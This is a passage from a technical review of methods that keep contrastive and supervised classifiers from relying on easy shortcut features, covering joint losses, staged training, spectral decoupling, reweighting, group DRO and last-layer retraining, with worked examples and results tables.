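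They also point out that the method is not suited to pixel-level shortcuts, since it acts on embeddings, and that one can't readily tell which features a shift has removed. Tests by Zhang and colleagues fit the calculation above. On Trifeature, the method raised shape accuracy from 81% to 99%. On CIFAR-MNIST, where the digit suppresses the photograph much more strongly, the method reached 11% photograph accuracy, compared with 29% for ordinary SimCLR.

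### Adding a supervised term

If labels are available for the hard feature, the loss can reward it directly. Xue and colleagues analysed a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \beta L_{\text{sup}} + (1 - \beta) L_{\text{unsup}}.$$

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β of hard negative sampling. The supervised loss merges the subclasses within a class, and the unsupervised loss can drop the class itself when the encoder has too few dimensions. For linear encoders and the spectral contrastive loss, Xue and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution of the joint loss can represent both class and subclass in a case where each separate loss fails.

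A simplified calculation without noise shows why. Under the unsupervised loss alone, each output dimension lowers the loss by 1, whichever feature it represents. Under the joint loss, a dimension still lowers the loss by 1 if it represents the class or the constant that all pictures share. If it represents any other feature, it lowers the loss by only $(1-\beta)^2$, because two pictures from the same class need not share that feature.

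In the earlier example, an encoder with four dimensions could represent only four of five features: a constant, the class (dog or truck), the subclass (large or small), a digit and a coloured frame. Trained with the unsupervised loss, it dropped the class, which had the smallest variance. With β = 0.5, the constant and the class each lower the loss by 1, and the other three features by 0.25 each. The encoder now keeps the constant and the class, and uses its other two dimensions for the features that vary most, which are the subclass and either the digit or the frame.

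The supervised term in the joint loss protects only the labelled feature, so the subclass still competes with the digit and the frame. If the subclass varied less than both, the encoder would drop it.

Xue and colleagues tested the joint loss on three datasets. As noted under class collapse, accuracy on CIFAR-100's fine categories rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. On the RandBit version of MNIST, digit accuracy rose from 61.2% with the unsupervised loss to 79.4% with the joint loss. This second gain is less surprising, because the joint loss used the same digit labels that the test measured. The third dataset, the RandBit version of CIFAR-100, can produce both failures at once.

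| Loss on CIFAR-100 with a random bit | Broad groups | 100 fine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Joint, β = 0.8 | 63.9% | 35.7% |

The joint loss did best on both tasks, but it beat the better of the two separate losses by less than three points. The weight also has to suit the data. Xue and colleagues used 0.5 on MNIST and 0.8 on the other two datasets. If the labels coincide with a shortcut, as when every image of a dog also contains a 3, the supervised term would reward the shortcut too.

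### Adding reconstruction

Li and colleagues proposed predictive contrastive learning, which adds a reconstruction task that needs no labels to the usual contrastive one. A decoder has to restore the input from the same representation, for example by filling in missing parts or adding colour. The user discards the decoder after training, so running the encoder takes no extra compute.

The reasoning follows from their view that contrastive training gets stuck close to the minimum. An encoder that ignores the dog cannot restore it, so the reconstruction loss stays high and keeps pushing the encoder to represent the dog. The contrastive term is still useful because it arranges the information so that a simple classifier can use it.

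Li and colleagues report better results than contrastive baselines on ImageNet, human poses, faces, and digits overlaid on photographs. Robinson and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that reconstruction involves a trade-off, preserving some features and harming others. Both can be true, since contrastive learning and reconstruction share one representation. Balestriero and LeCun's analysis of autoencoders also suggests that the outcome depends on the image. When a small digit is overlaid on a large photograph, a reconstruction term is more likely to restore the photograph than the digit, because the photograph covers more pixels.

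### Shortcuts planted in captions

The same problem arises when a model learns to match images with captions. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) measures it by giving each image in the Flickr30k and MS-COCO datasets a unique number. The number is overlaid on the image as handwritten digits and added to the end of each of its five captions. The paper then fine-tunes CLIP on these data and trains a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

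With the numbers present at test time, both models matched images and captions perfectly. Without them, VSE++ scored almost zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so it had lost features it once used. When only the images or only the captions had numbers, performance hardly changed. The damage therefore came from the shared number, not from the digits covering part of the image.

Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training can never produce an image representation that contains everything in several captions. For example, one caption may mention that a car is red and another that it stands on a street. In their theorem, an encoder trained on one caption discards what only the other describes. But the theorem assumes that training keeps only the minimum information needed to match a caption, and InfoNCE has no explicit term that enforces this, so the experiment is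 stronger evidence than the theorem.

The researchers tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. Latent target decoding is a form of reconstruction in which a small decoder uses the caption's representation to predict the representation that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained language model, gives the same caption. The table shows the results when no numbers are present at test time. The score is the sum of six retrieval accuracies, with a maximum of 600.

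| Model and data | No numbers in training | Numbers, ordinary loss | Numbers, with decoding | Numbers, with feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

For CLIP, decoding recovered about a quarter of the lost performance on both datasets. Feature modification recovered about a quarter on MS-COCO and just over half on Flickr30k. For VSE++, decoding recovered two thirds of the lost performance on Flickr30k but only a fifth on MS-COCO, and feature modification recovered none.

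Feature modification may mainly help an encoder keep features it already has, which would explain the difference between the two models. CLIP started with a rich representation of images and text, while VSE++ had to learn everything during training. A number unique to each image is enough to solve the contrastive task completely, so even a gradient several times as large would have done little to make VSE++ learn more. Decoding still provides a training signal after the contrastive task is solved, which would explain why it still worked.

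Neither remedy reliably helps on clean data. Decoding raised the VSE++ score from 409.0 to 419.6 on Flickr30k and left CLIP's almost unchanged. In a separate comparison, feature modification lowered the VSE++ score from 409.3 to 400.7.

### Training in stages

Proposition 2 implies that an encoder must learn new features if all its negatives share the features it already uses, but that it will then lose the old ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, multistage contrastive learning, allows this but keeps the earlier encoders. It works as follows.

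1. Train an encoder in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the training examples into clusters by their representations. If the encoder mainly represents the digit, each cluster will contain mostly similar digits.
3. Train another encoder, drawing each anchor's negatives only from the anchor's own cluster. The digit no longer separates them, so this encoder has to use something else.
4. Cluster again by the new representations. In the next stage, negatives must share the anchor's cluster from every earlier stage.
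5. After the last stage, join the representations from all the encoders into one long vector.

The clusters must stay large enough to fill a batch, which limits the number of stages. With 100,000 pictures and batches of 500, there can be at most 200 groups, enough for three stages of five clusters each.

On CIFAR-MNIST, three stages raised photograph accuracy from 29% to 87%, while digit accuracy stayed at about 99%. On Trifeature, shape accuracy rose from 81% to 100%. The gains on faces were small, from 75% to 79% for smiling and one point each for hair colour and gender. Staged training takes several times as long as a single run and produces a longer representation. The comparison did not include several ordinary encoders joined together. The extra training and length could explain the small gains, but probably not the much larger gain on CIFAR-MNIST.

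In a run with seven stages and only two clusters per stage, the first four encoders represented the digit but not the photograph. The fifth switched to the photograph, and its accuracy on digits fell, as Proposition 2 would predict. The joined representation retained information about both the digit and the photograph.

The method also works with CLIP. Zhang and colleagues kept the text encoder fixed and tuned the last six blocks of the image encoder in three further stages, using about 12 million images with captions. They tested the result on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP encodes similarly but that differ in one of nine attributes. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for a vision transformer, and from 19.3% to 24.4% for a ResNet-50.

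| Attribute, vision transformer | Original CLIP | After staged training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| State and condition | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Quantity and count | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Text in the image | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Orientation and direction | 26.7% | 6.7% |

The scores move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies only 15 test items per attribute, so the score for any single attribute is unreliable. Some of the overall gain may also come from the extra training, since the baseline was the original CLIP, not a version tuned on the same captions in the ordinary way. The orientation score fell, which shows that joining representations does not always preserve what the first encoder could do. The final image encoder had 75% more parameters.

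### Fisher contrastive learning

InfoNCE stops rewarding an encoder once it can pick out the positive example. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a criterion that sums how well each direction in the representation separates the images. They define suppression by the errors of linear probes, so an encoder can contain all the information about a dog and still count as suppressing it if only a nonlinear probe can extract that information.

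Fisher contrastive learning treats each of the $N$ pictures in a batch as a class with two members, its views $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$. With $\mu_i$ as the average of the two and $\mu$ as the average over the batch, it calculates the variation within pictures and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_i \left(z_i^{(1)} - z_i^{(2)}\right)\left(z_i^{(1)} - z_i^{(2)}\right)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \mu)(\mu_i - \mu)^\top.$$

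The loss is

$$L = -\log \operatorname{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the trace is simply $\sum_j b_j/(w_j + \lambda)$, where $b_j$ and $w_j$ are the variation between and within pictures along dimension $j$.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and every dimension in use has $b = 1$. The digit is identical in both views, so $w = 0$, while the dog changes a little, so $w = 0.1$. An encoder with two dimensions could use them in three ways.

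| What the two dimensions represent | Score |
|---|---|
| Digit, nothing | 10 |
| Digit, dog | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Digit, digit | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Adding the dog raises the score even though the digit already separates the pictures, which is the advantage over InfoNCE. But copying the digit into the second dimension raises it even more.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee excludes such copies because it assumes that the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Under this constraint, they prove that a linear probe on the best encoder can recover the $d$ features that best survive augmentation, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, but the training loss does not impose the constraint. Wu and colleagues also show that the score can reward pure noise, and that VICReg selects the same features under the same constraint.

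The guarantee is also limited because every uncorrelated function of the input counts as a separate feature. A digit with ten values provides nine such functions, and a 15-bit code provides 32,767. If the augmentations never change the code and the network can represent all these functions, they fill every dimension and leave none to represent the dog.

One simulation used two classes of points that differed in two coordinates and had 16 other coordinates unrelated to the class. In a single run, a classifier on the frozen representation was 85.3% accurate with the Fisher loss and 58.0% with SimCLR.

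They then applied the method to acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that can kill quickly but responds well to early treatment. They pretrained the encoder on unlabelled images of white blood cells, then fine-tuned it on data from 82 patients to distinguish this leukaemia from related ones. On 24 new patients, the method gave 18 correct diagnoses (75.0%), compared with 17 (70.8%) for VICReg and 16 (66.7%) for SimCLR.

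Such small differences could easily be chance. The researchers also used Adam to pretrain with the Fisher loss and other optimisers to pretrain with the other losses, so the loss may not be the cause. Nobody identified an easy feature that suppressed signs of leukaemia in these images, so the result is weak evidence about suppression.

### Choosing between the changes

Changing the temperature or adding implicit feature modification takes little effort to try, provided there is a probe for every feature that matters. If the easy feature identifies nearly every example, staged training has the best results so far among methods without labels, but it requires several training runs. If labels for the hard feature are available, the joint loss is a more direct choice.

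| Change | What it needs to know | What it recovered | What it left suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature, harder negatives | Which features matter, to choose the setting | Shape and texture on Trifeature; attributes of faces | Colour in some Trifeature experiments; most of the photograph on CIFAR-MNIST |
| Implicit feature modification | The size of the shift | Shape on Trifeature; 0.7 points on ImageNet100; 26% to 55% of CLIP's lost retrieval score | The photograph on CIFAR-MNIST; everything but the number in VSE++ |
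| Joint supervised and unsupervised loss | Labels for the hard feature | Fine categories on CIFAR-100, from 26.1% to 41.4%; digits on RandBit, from 61.2% to 79.4% | Much of the fine detail; in theory, unlabelled features that vary little |
| Reconstructing captions | A pretrained language model's representation of each caption | 19% to 67% of the lost retrieval score | The rest, including four fifths of the loss for VSE++ on MS-COCO |
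| Staged training | The number of clusters and stages | The photograph on CIFAR-MNIST, from 29% to 87%; CLIP's average on MMVP, from 20.0% to 32.6% | Text and orientation in CLIP |
| Fisher contrastive learning | The value of λ | Class structure in one simulation; two more correct diagnoses than SimCLR among 24 patients | Unknown, since no test used images with a planted shortcut |

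## Changing the supervised loss

Changing the loss can reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut without changing the data or architecture. Some modified losses require no knowledge of the shortcut, while others require the designer to label each training photograph with its group, such as "dog with an 8".

### Penalising large outputs

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, replaces weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, with a penalty on the network's output $f(x)$. With the margin $m = y f(x)$, the loss on one example is

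$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2.$$

Under plain cross-entropy, a network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses. With the penalty, extra confidence eventually raises the loss. The loss is lowest at the margin $m$ where the gradient factor $1/(1+e^m)$ equals $\lambda m$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, this margin is 1.63 and the gradient factor there is 0.16, compared with 0.007 at a margin of 5.

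Suppose 95% of the photographs carry the right digit and 5% the wrong one, and a linear classifier receives the digit with strength 4 and the object with strength 1. The table shows the best weights under each penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Penalty | Weight on the digit | Weight on the object | Margin, right digit | Margin, wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.88 | −1.12 |
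| Spectral decoupling | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

A classifier trained with weight decay gets every exception wrong, because using the digit lets it fit the other 95% with little penalty. If it is trained with spectral decoupling instead, it must ignore the digit to reach the ideal margin on every photograph.

Pezeshki and colleagues derive the method from equations for how each example's gradient factor $\alpha_i$ changes during training. With weight decay, these equations are linked, so a strong feature in some examples affects what the network learns from the others. With the output penalty, the links cancel, leaving

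$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Like the theorem about gradient starvation, this result covers only very wide networks. It also doesn't determine which features produce the outputs, so a wide network could still reach the ideal margins by memorising noise.

The method needs some photographs in which the features disagree. Without them, a linear classifier that starts at zero still learns the digit and the object in a 4 to 1 ratio.

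On the interlocking crescents, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network had still learned colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank images with reversed colours, the same as the plain network. But it was much less confident on those images, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers chose the settings using the reversed test images, which a practitioner would not normally have.

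On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty pulled the outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero, with a separate value and strength for each class. The researchers chose these four settings by worst-group performance, so they needed group labels for tuning, although the loss doesn't use them.

### Giving every example the same margin

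Puli and colleagues argue instead that spectral decoupling works because it favours equal margins over the maximum-margin solution. A classifier that uses a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin.

For their linear task, they prove that equal margins rule out the shortcut if there are more training examples than values in each input. When the margins are equal, each example adds one equation, $y_i\, w \cdot x_i = b$, where $b$ is the shared margin. A weight of $b$ on the core feature and zero on everything else satisfies every equation. With more equations than unknowns and random noise in the inputs, this is the only solution.

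They call losses of this kind margin control. Spectral decoupling is one example, and they add three others:

- **Damped loss.** This is cross-entropy applied to $m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))$ instead of $m$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $T$ is a chosen scale. The damped value rises to $0.278T$, which it reaches at a margin of about $1.28T$, and then falls.
- **Stitched loss.** This is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin of $u$. Beyond that, it treats $m$ as $2u - m$. With $u = 2$, a margin of 5 therefore costs as much as a margin of −1.
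- **Log penalty.** This adds $\lambda \log(1 + m^2)$ to cross-entropy, which penalises very large margins less severely than spectral decoupling does.

All three keep a gradient on photographs that the network already classifies confidently. If the digit makes the margin too large on most photographs and too small on the exceptions, reducing the weight on the digit improves both margins. On the linear task, the damped loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy, compared with less than 40% for plain cross-entropy. In a neural network on similar data, margin control reached 100%, while plain cross-entropy did worse than chance.

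The argument holds only if the core feature determines the label. If some dogs are half hidden or some labels are wrong, equal margins may force the network to memorise those examples. If the dog and the digit both always predict the label correctly, equalising the margins doesn't favour one over the other. A network with more weights than training examples can equalise the margins in many ways, so the theorem no longer identifies the solution.

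### Making the network forget an easy feature

The feature sieve removes features from the early layers of a network. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) assume that easy features appear in these layers first, then spread through the later layers, where they prevent the network from learning harder ones. Training alternates between two tasks.

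1. Attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label. Its gradients don't change the main network, so it can use only features that are already there. The main network trains as usual.
2. After a fixed number of steps, freeze the auxiliary network and change the layers below it so that it can no longer tell the classes apart.

The second task uses a forgetting loss. If there are $n$ classes and the auxiliary network gives class $c$ a probability of $q_c$, the loss is

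$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \log q_c.$$

For two classes, this loss is 2.31 if the auxiliary network is 99% sure of one of them, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the network gives each a probability of 50%. If the digit made the confident prediction possible, the early layers have to stop passing on the digit, and the later layers need another way to identify the dog.

Tiwari and Shenoy tested this on images where an easy and a hard feature both predicted the label perfectly. On coloured digits, the sieve raised accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5% when the colours were shuffled. On images that paired digits with photographs of cars or trucks, it raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 62.4% when the digits were shuffled. Linear probes showed that the vehicle had become easier to decode from the later layers, but the classifier still made limited use of it.

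These results depended on validation images in which the unwanted feature was random. If colour is the core feature, the sieve could damage a classifier that already works. When the researchers used validation images that favoured colour, they could choose settings that kept the colour feature, and accuracy with shuffled shapes was 99.6%.

In a more realistic test, networks learned to recognise six human activities, such as climbing. Every training image showed the activity against its usual background, and the test images showed it against others. When the researchers used a fifth of the test images to choose the sieve's settings, it reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. When they took the validation images from the training set instead, the figures were 65.8% and 35.3%. The sieve can therefore help even when no validation image shows an activity against an unusual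 background. But the accuracy of ordinary training differed by 17 points between the two comparisons, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

### Reconstructing features from the outputs

The sieve removes an easy feature to make room for others, but training can instead make the final layer use more of what the encoder already represents. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) proposes that networks rely on easy features partly because they store many copies of them. In one of its experiments, a small network learned to tell handwritten 1s from 5s on coloured backgrounds. Of the 32 numbers in the network's representation, 26 closely followed the colour and only 4 the shape, although shape was the better predictor.

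A maximum-margin final layer favours features that appear several times in the representation. Suppose the digit appears five times and the object once, and both are equally informative. The maximum-margin layer, which has the smallest weights for a given margin, gives all six entries the same weight, so the digit has five times as much influence as the object.

The remedy adds a second network $T$, which has to reconstruct the representation $h(x)$ from the classifier's outputs $W^\top h(x)$. The extra loss is

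$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert h(x) - T(W^\top h(x)) \rVert.$$

If the outputs ignore the object, $T$ can't recover the entry that represents it. When the loss counts only the largest error in any entry, failing to recover five copies of the digit adds no more loss than failing to recover one. In this simplified case, Addepalli and colleagues prove that the best final layer gives the digit and the object equal total weight.

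Training has three stages. The first is ordinary training. The second freezes the encoder and retrains the final layer with cross-entropy and the reconstruction loss. The third freezes the new final layer and trains the encoder with the same two losses.

The table shows results on images that pair each of ten digits with a category of CIFAR-10 photographs. To test the model's use of the photograph, the researchers replaced each digit's representation with an average one.

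| Training | Accuracy using the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.9% |
| New final layer, cross-entropy only | 52.7% |
| New final layer with reconstruction | 59.1% |
| Encoder then trained with reconstruction | 68.1% |

The third stage improved the encoder as well as the classifier. When the researchers fitted another final layer on images with random digits, it recognised 77.4% of the photographs, up from 65.1% after ordinary training. However, this network used separate encoders for the digit and the photograph, so the two did not share filters or dimensions. It could be harder to keep features of both in a single encoder.

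Reconstruction raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8% on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections whose test images differ from the training images in source or style. Most of the gain came from two collections, and accuracy hardly changed on another.

The method assumes that whatever varies in the representation is worth using. It does not distinguish between a watermark and a dog, and Addepalli and colleagues did not test it with strongly irrelevant features. They also warn against training the whole network with the reconstruction loss from the start, because the encoder could fill its representation with copies of the digit, which $T$ could reconstruct easily, making the bias worse.

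Encouraging a classifier to use more features, with any loss, is a mistake when the harder-to-learn features are unreliable, as the watermarks were in the experiments by Marty and colleagues.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

If the groups are known, a simple remedy is to weight each example's loss, usually by one over the size of its group. Dogs with an 8 then count as much in total as dogs with a 3. This works for models too simple to fit every example, because the weights affect which errors they make, but a large network can fit every example.

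A dataset contains 95 photographs of trucks at $x = -1$ and 5 of dogs at $x = 1$. For simplicity, the two groups are also the two classes. The classifier $f(x) = wx + b$ predicts "dog" when $x$ is above the threshold $-b/w$. The table shows this threshold if $b$ always takes the best value for the current $w$.

| Weight $w$ | Threshold with plain cross-entropy | Threshold with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
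| 1 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0 |

At $w = 1$, the unweighted classifier gets all the dogs wrong and the reweighted one gets them right. Because the groups are separable, both can keep lowering their loss by increasing $w$, and their thresholds converge. At large margins, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by $r$ gives

$$r e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln r)}.$$

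A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.94. This matters when the margin is 3 but hardly matters when it is 100. In the limit of large margins, only the positions of the examples determine the boundary. If the maximum-margin classifier relies on a shortcut and memorised noise, as in the theorem by Puli and colleagues, reweighting still leads to that classifier.

Real networks behave similarly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the loss on one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The loss weights had a strong effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of the test labels,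 about as often as networks trained with the same loss weights from different random starts (78%).

Stopping early preserves the effect because the margins are still small. A strong penalty on the weights does the same by preventing $w$ from growing. If it holds $w$ at 2 in the example, the two thresholds stay 0.87 apart. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off units but does not penalise large weights, did not. Because the influence of the group weights also depends on the strength of the weight decay, the two have to be tuned together.

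Early in training, reweighting also changes the order of learning. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a two-layer linear model like the one used to explain why gradient descent learns strong components first. Without reweighting, if the large classes have ten times as many examples as the small ones, the network learns to tell the large classes apart about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as fast as the small ones. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its size makes the two speeds equal, but the network ends at the same solution as it would without the weights.

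They saw a similar order in a convolutional network trained on two digit classes with 100 examples each and two with 10. With plain cross-entropy, the network separated the large classes by step 40 and the small ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. These experiments concern rare classes, so they only indirectly support early stopping for rare shortcut groups.

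The problem is also specific to certain losses. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the reported failures all involved losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. With a loss that falls like $1/m$, the unweighted threshold in the example would stay at about 0.63 however large $w$ became, and the reweighted threshold would stay at 0. Reweighting would still affect the threshold after the classifier had fitted every photograph.

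Restoring the effect of the weights doesn't guarantee better results on new data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) notes that regularisation and early stopping also change the margins, which can improve or worsen generalisation.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest average loss of any group:

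$$\min_\theta \max_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ contains the network's weights, $g$ is a group and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on photographs with the right digit and 2 on the 5% with the wrong one. Ordinary training minimises the average, 0.195, while group DRO works on the 2. If another group later has the highest loss, the focus moves there, whereas ordinary reweighting keeps its weights fixed.

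The method still fails in a network that fits every training example. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) observe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that when the average training loss is close to zero, the worst group's training loss is too. The network does poorly on new data from that group because what it learned from the group's few training examples doesn't generalise, and this failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

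With unusually strong weight decay or early stopping, the network can't drive the loss on every group to zero, so group DRO has to trade off the losses of different groups. Under this regularization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

Group DRO requires the designer to name the right groups. If the groups separate dogs by digit but the network relies on a watermark, the losses may be equal across groups and hide that reliance. A group with many wrong labels can also keep the highest loss because of those labels rather than a shortcut. And if every dog appears with a 3, Group DRO has no dogs with other digits to train on.

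### Which gains survive equal tuning

In the most informative comparison, from 2023, Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method and trained them all with Adam. They included two methods that infer the groups from a first classifier. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to the examples that classifier gets wrong, and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) pulls together examples with the same label but different inferred groups. The task in the third dataset, CivilComments, is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first figure in each cell comes from tuning with group labels in the validation data, and the second from tuning without them.

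| Loss or method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
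| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Spectral decoupling's advantage on CelebA shrank from 43 points in the original paper to 9 here. Its score was similar in both, so most of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline. It still gained 9 or 10 points on all three datasets when tuned with group labels, and 7 to 13 points without them. JTT gained a lot on CivilComments with group labels but scored below the baseline without them. Each figure averages only two runs, and plain cross-entropy on CelebA varied by 9 points, so small differences between the margin-control losses mean little.

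Hyperparameter tuning alone can have a similar effect to margin control. On CelebA, plain cross-entropy had 20 points higher worst-group accuracy with one combination of learning rate and weight decay than with another. In the better run, the loss was about 0.4 both on examples that fit the shortcut and on those that contradict it, so their margins were similar. Puli and colleagues suggest that the large learning rate and weight decay made training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing.

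Comparisons also need to use the same optimiser, because Vasudeva and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on these datasets in 2025 by replacing SGD with Adam. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all the methods in this section under equal tuning. Puli and colleagues' comparison did not include the feature sieve, reconstruction or group DRO, so it is unclear how much of these methods' reported gains would remain in such a comparison.

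A sensible order is to tune plain cross-entropy first, including the weight decay and stopping point, and then try spectral decoupling or the log penalty, which add almost no computation. Group DRO is also worth comparing if reliable group labels are available. If the training data contains no counterexamples, the feature sieve has the most direct evidence, but checking that it erased the right feature requires a few validation images without the shortcut.

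## Recovering an unused feature after training

If a classifier relies on the stamped digit but its encoder still represents the dog, training a new final layer may be enough to fix the classifier. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) developed this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining.

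### Last-layer retraining

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on data that contain the shortcut.
2. Collect a small labelled set in which all groups are equally common, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, the researchers used about 500 validation images.
3. Discard the final layer, freeze the encoder and compute the representation $z_i$ of each image in the small set. Rescale each entry to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
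4. Fit a new final layer with weights $w$ and offset $b$ by logistic regression. For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

5. Repeat step 4 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The penalty in step 4 sets many of the weights to exactly zero. This helps because a ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 entries, about four times the number of images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

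On Waterbirds, a network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the dog detector works the same way. The dog adds 2 to the score for "dog", the digit 3 adds 5, and the digit 8 subtracts 5. A dog with a 3 scores 7, but a dog with an 8 scores −3, so the detector misclassifies it. In the balanced set, the digit misleads as often as it helps, so the new layer gives it almost no weight and both dogs score about 2.

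The table shows accuracy in per cent. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is the presence of negation words such as "never".

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new final layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new final layer |
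|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new final layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. Training it requires group labels only for the small set, whereas group DRO needs them for all the training data. However, last-layer retraining learns from validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning.

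The new layer can work better when it is trained on examples the encoder has not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused a balanced subset of the encoder's training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. When they kept the minority groups out of the encoder's training and used them only for the new layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, though on Waterbirds this made no difference. Encoders probably memorise some of the exceptions they are trained on, which makes those examples less useful for correcting the final layer. Someone with few counterexamples may therefore do better to save them for this step.

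### Evidence that the core feature was outweighed

In one test, the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94.0% when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network could recognise the birds almost as well, but on ordinary images the background had more influence on its predictions.

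In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used last-layer retraining to test whether specialised training methods improve the encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the final layer changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across their datasets, no group-based method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining. Most of the benefit of these methods therefore came from weighting the features better in the final layer.

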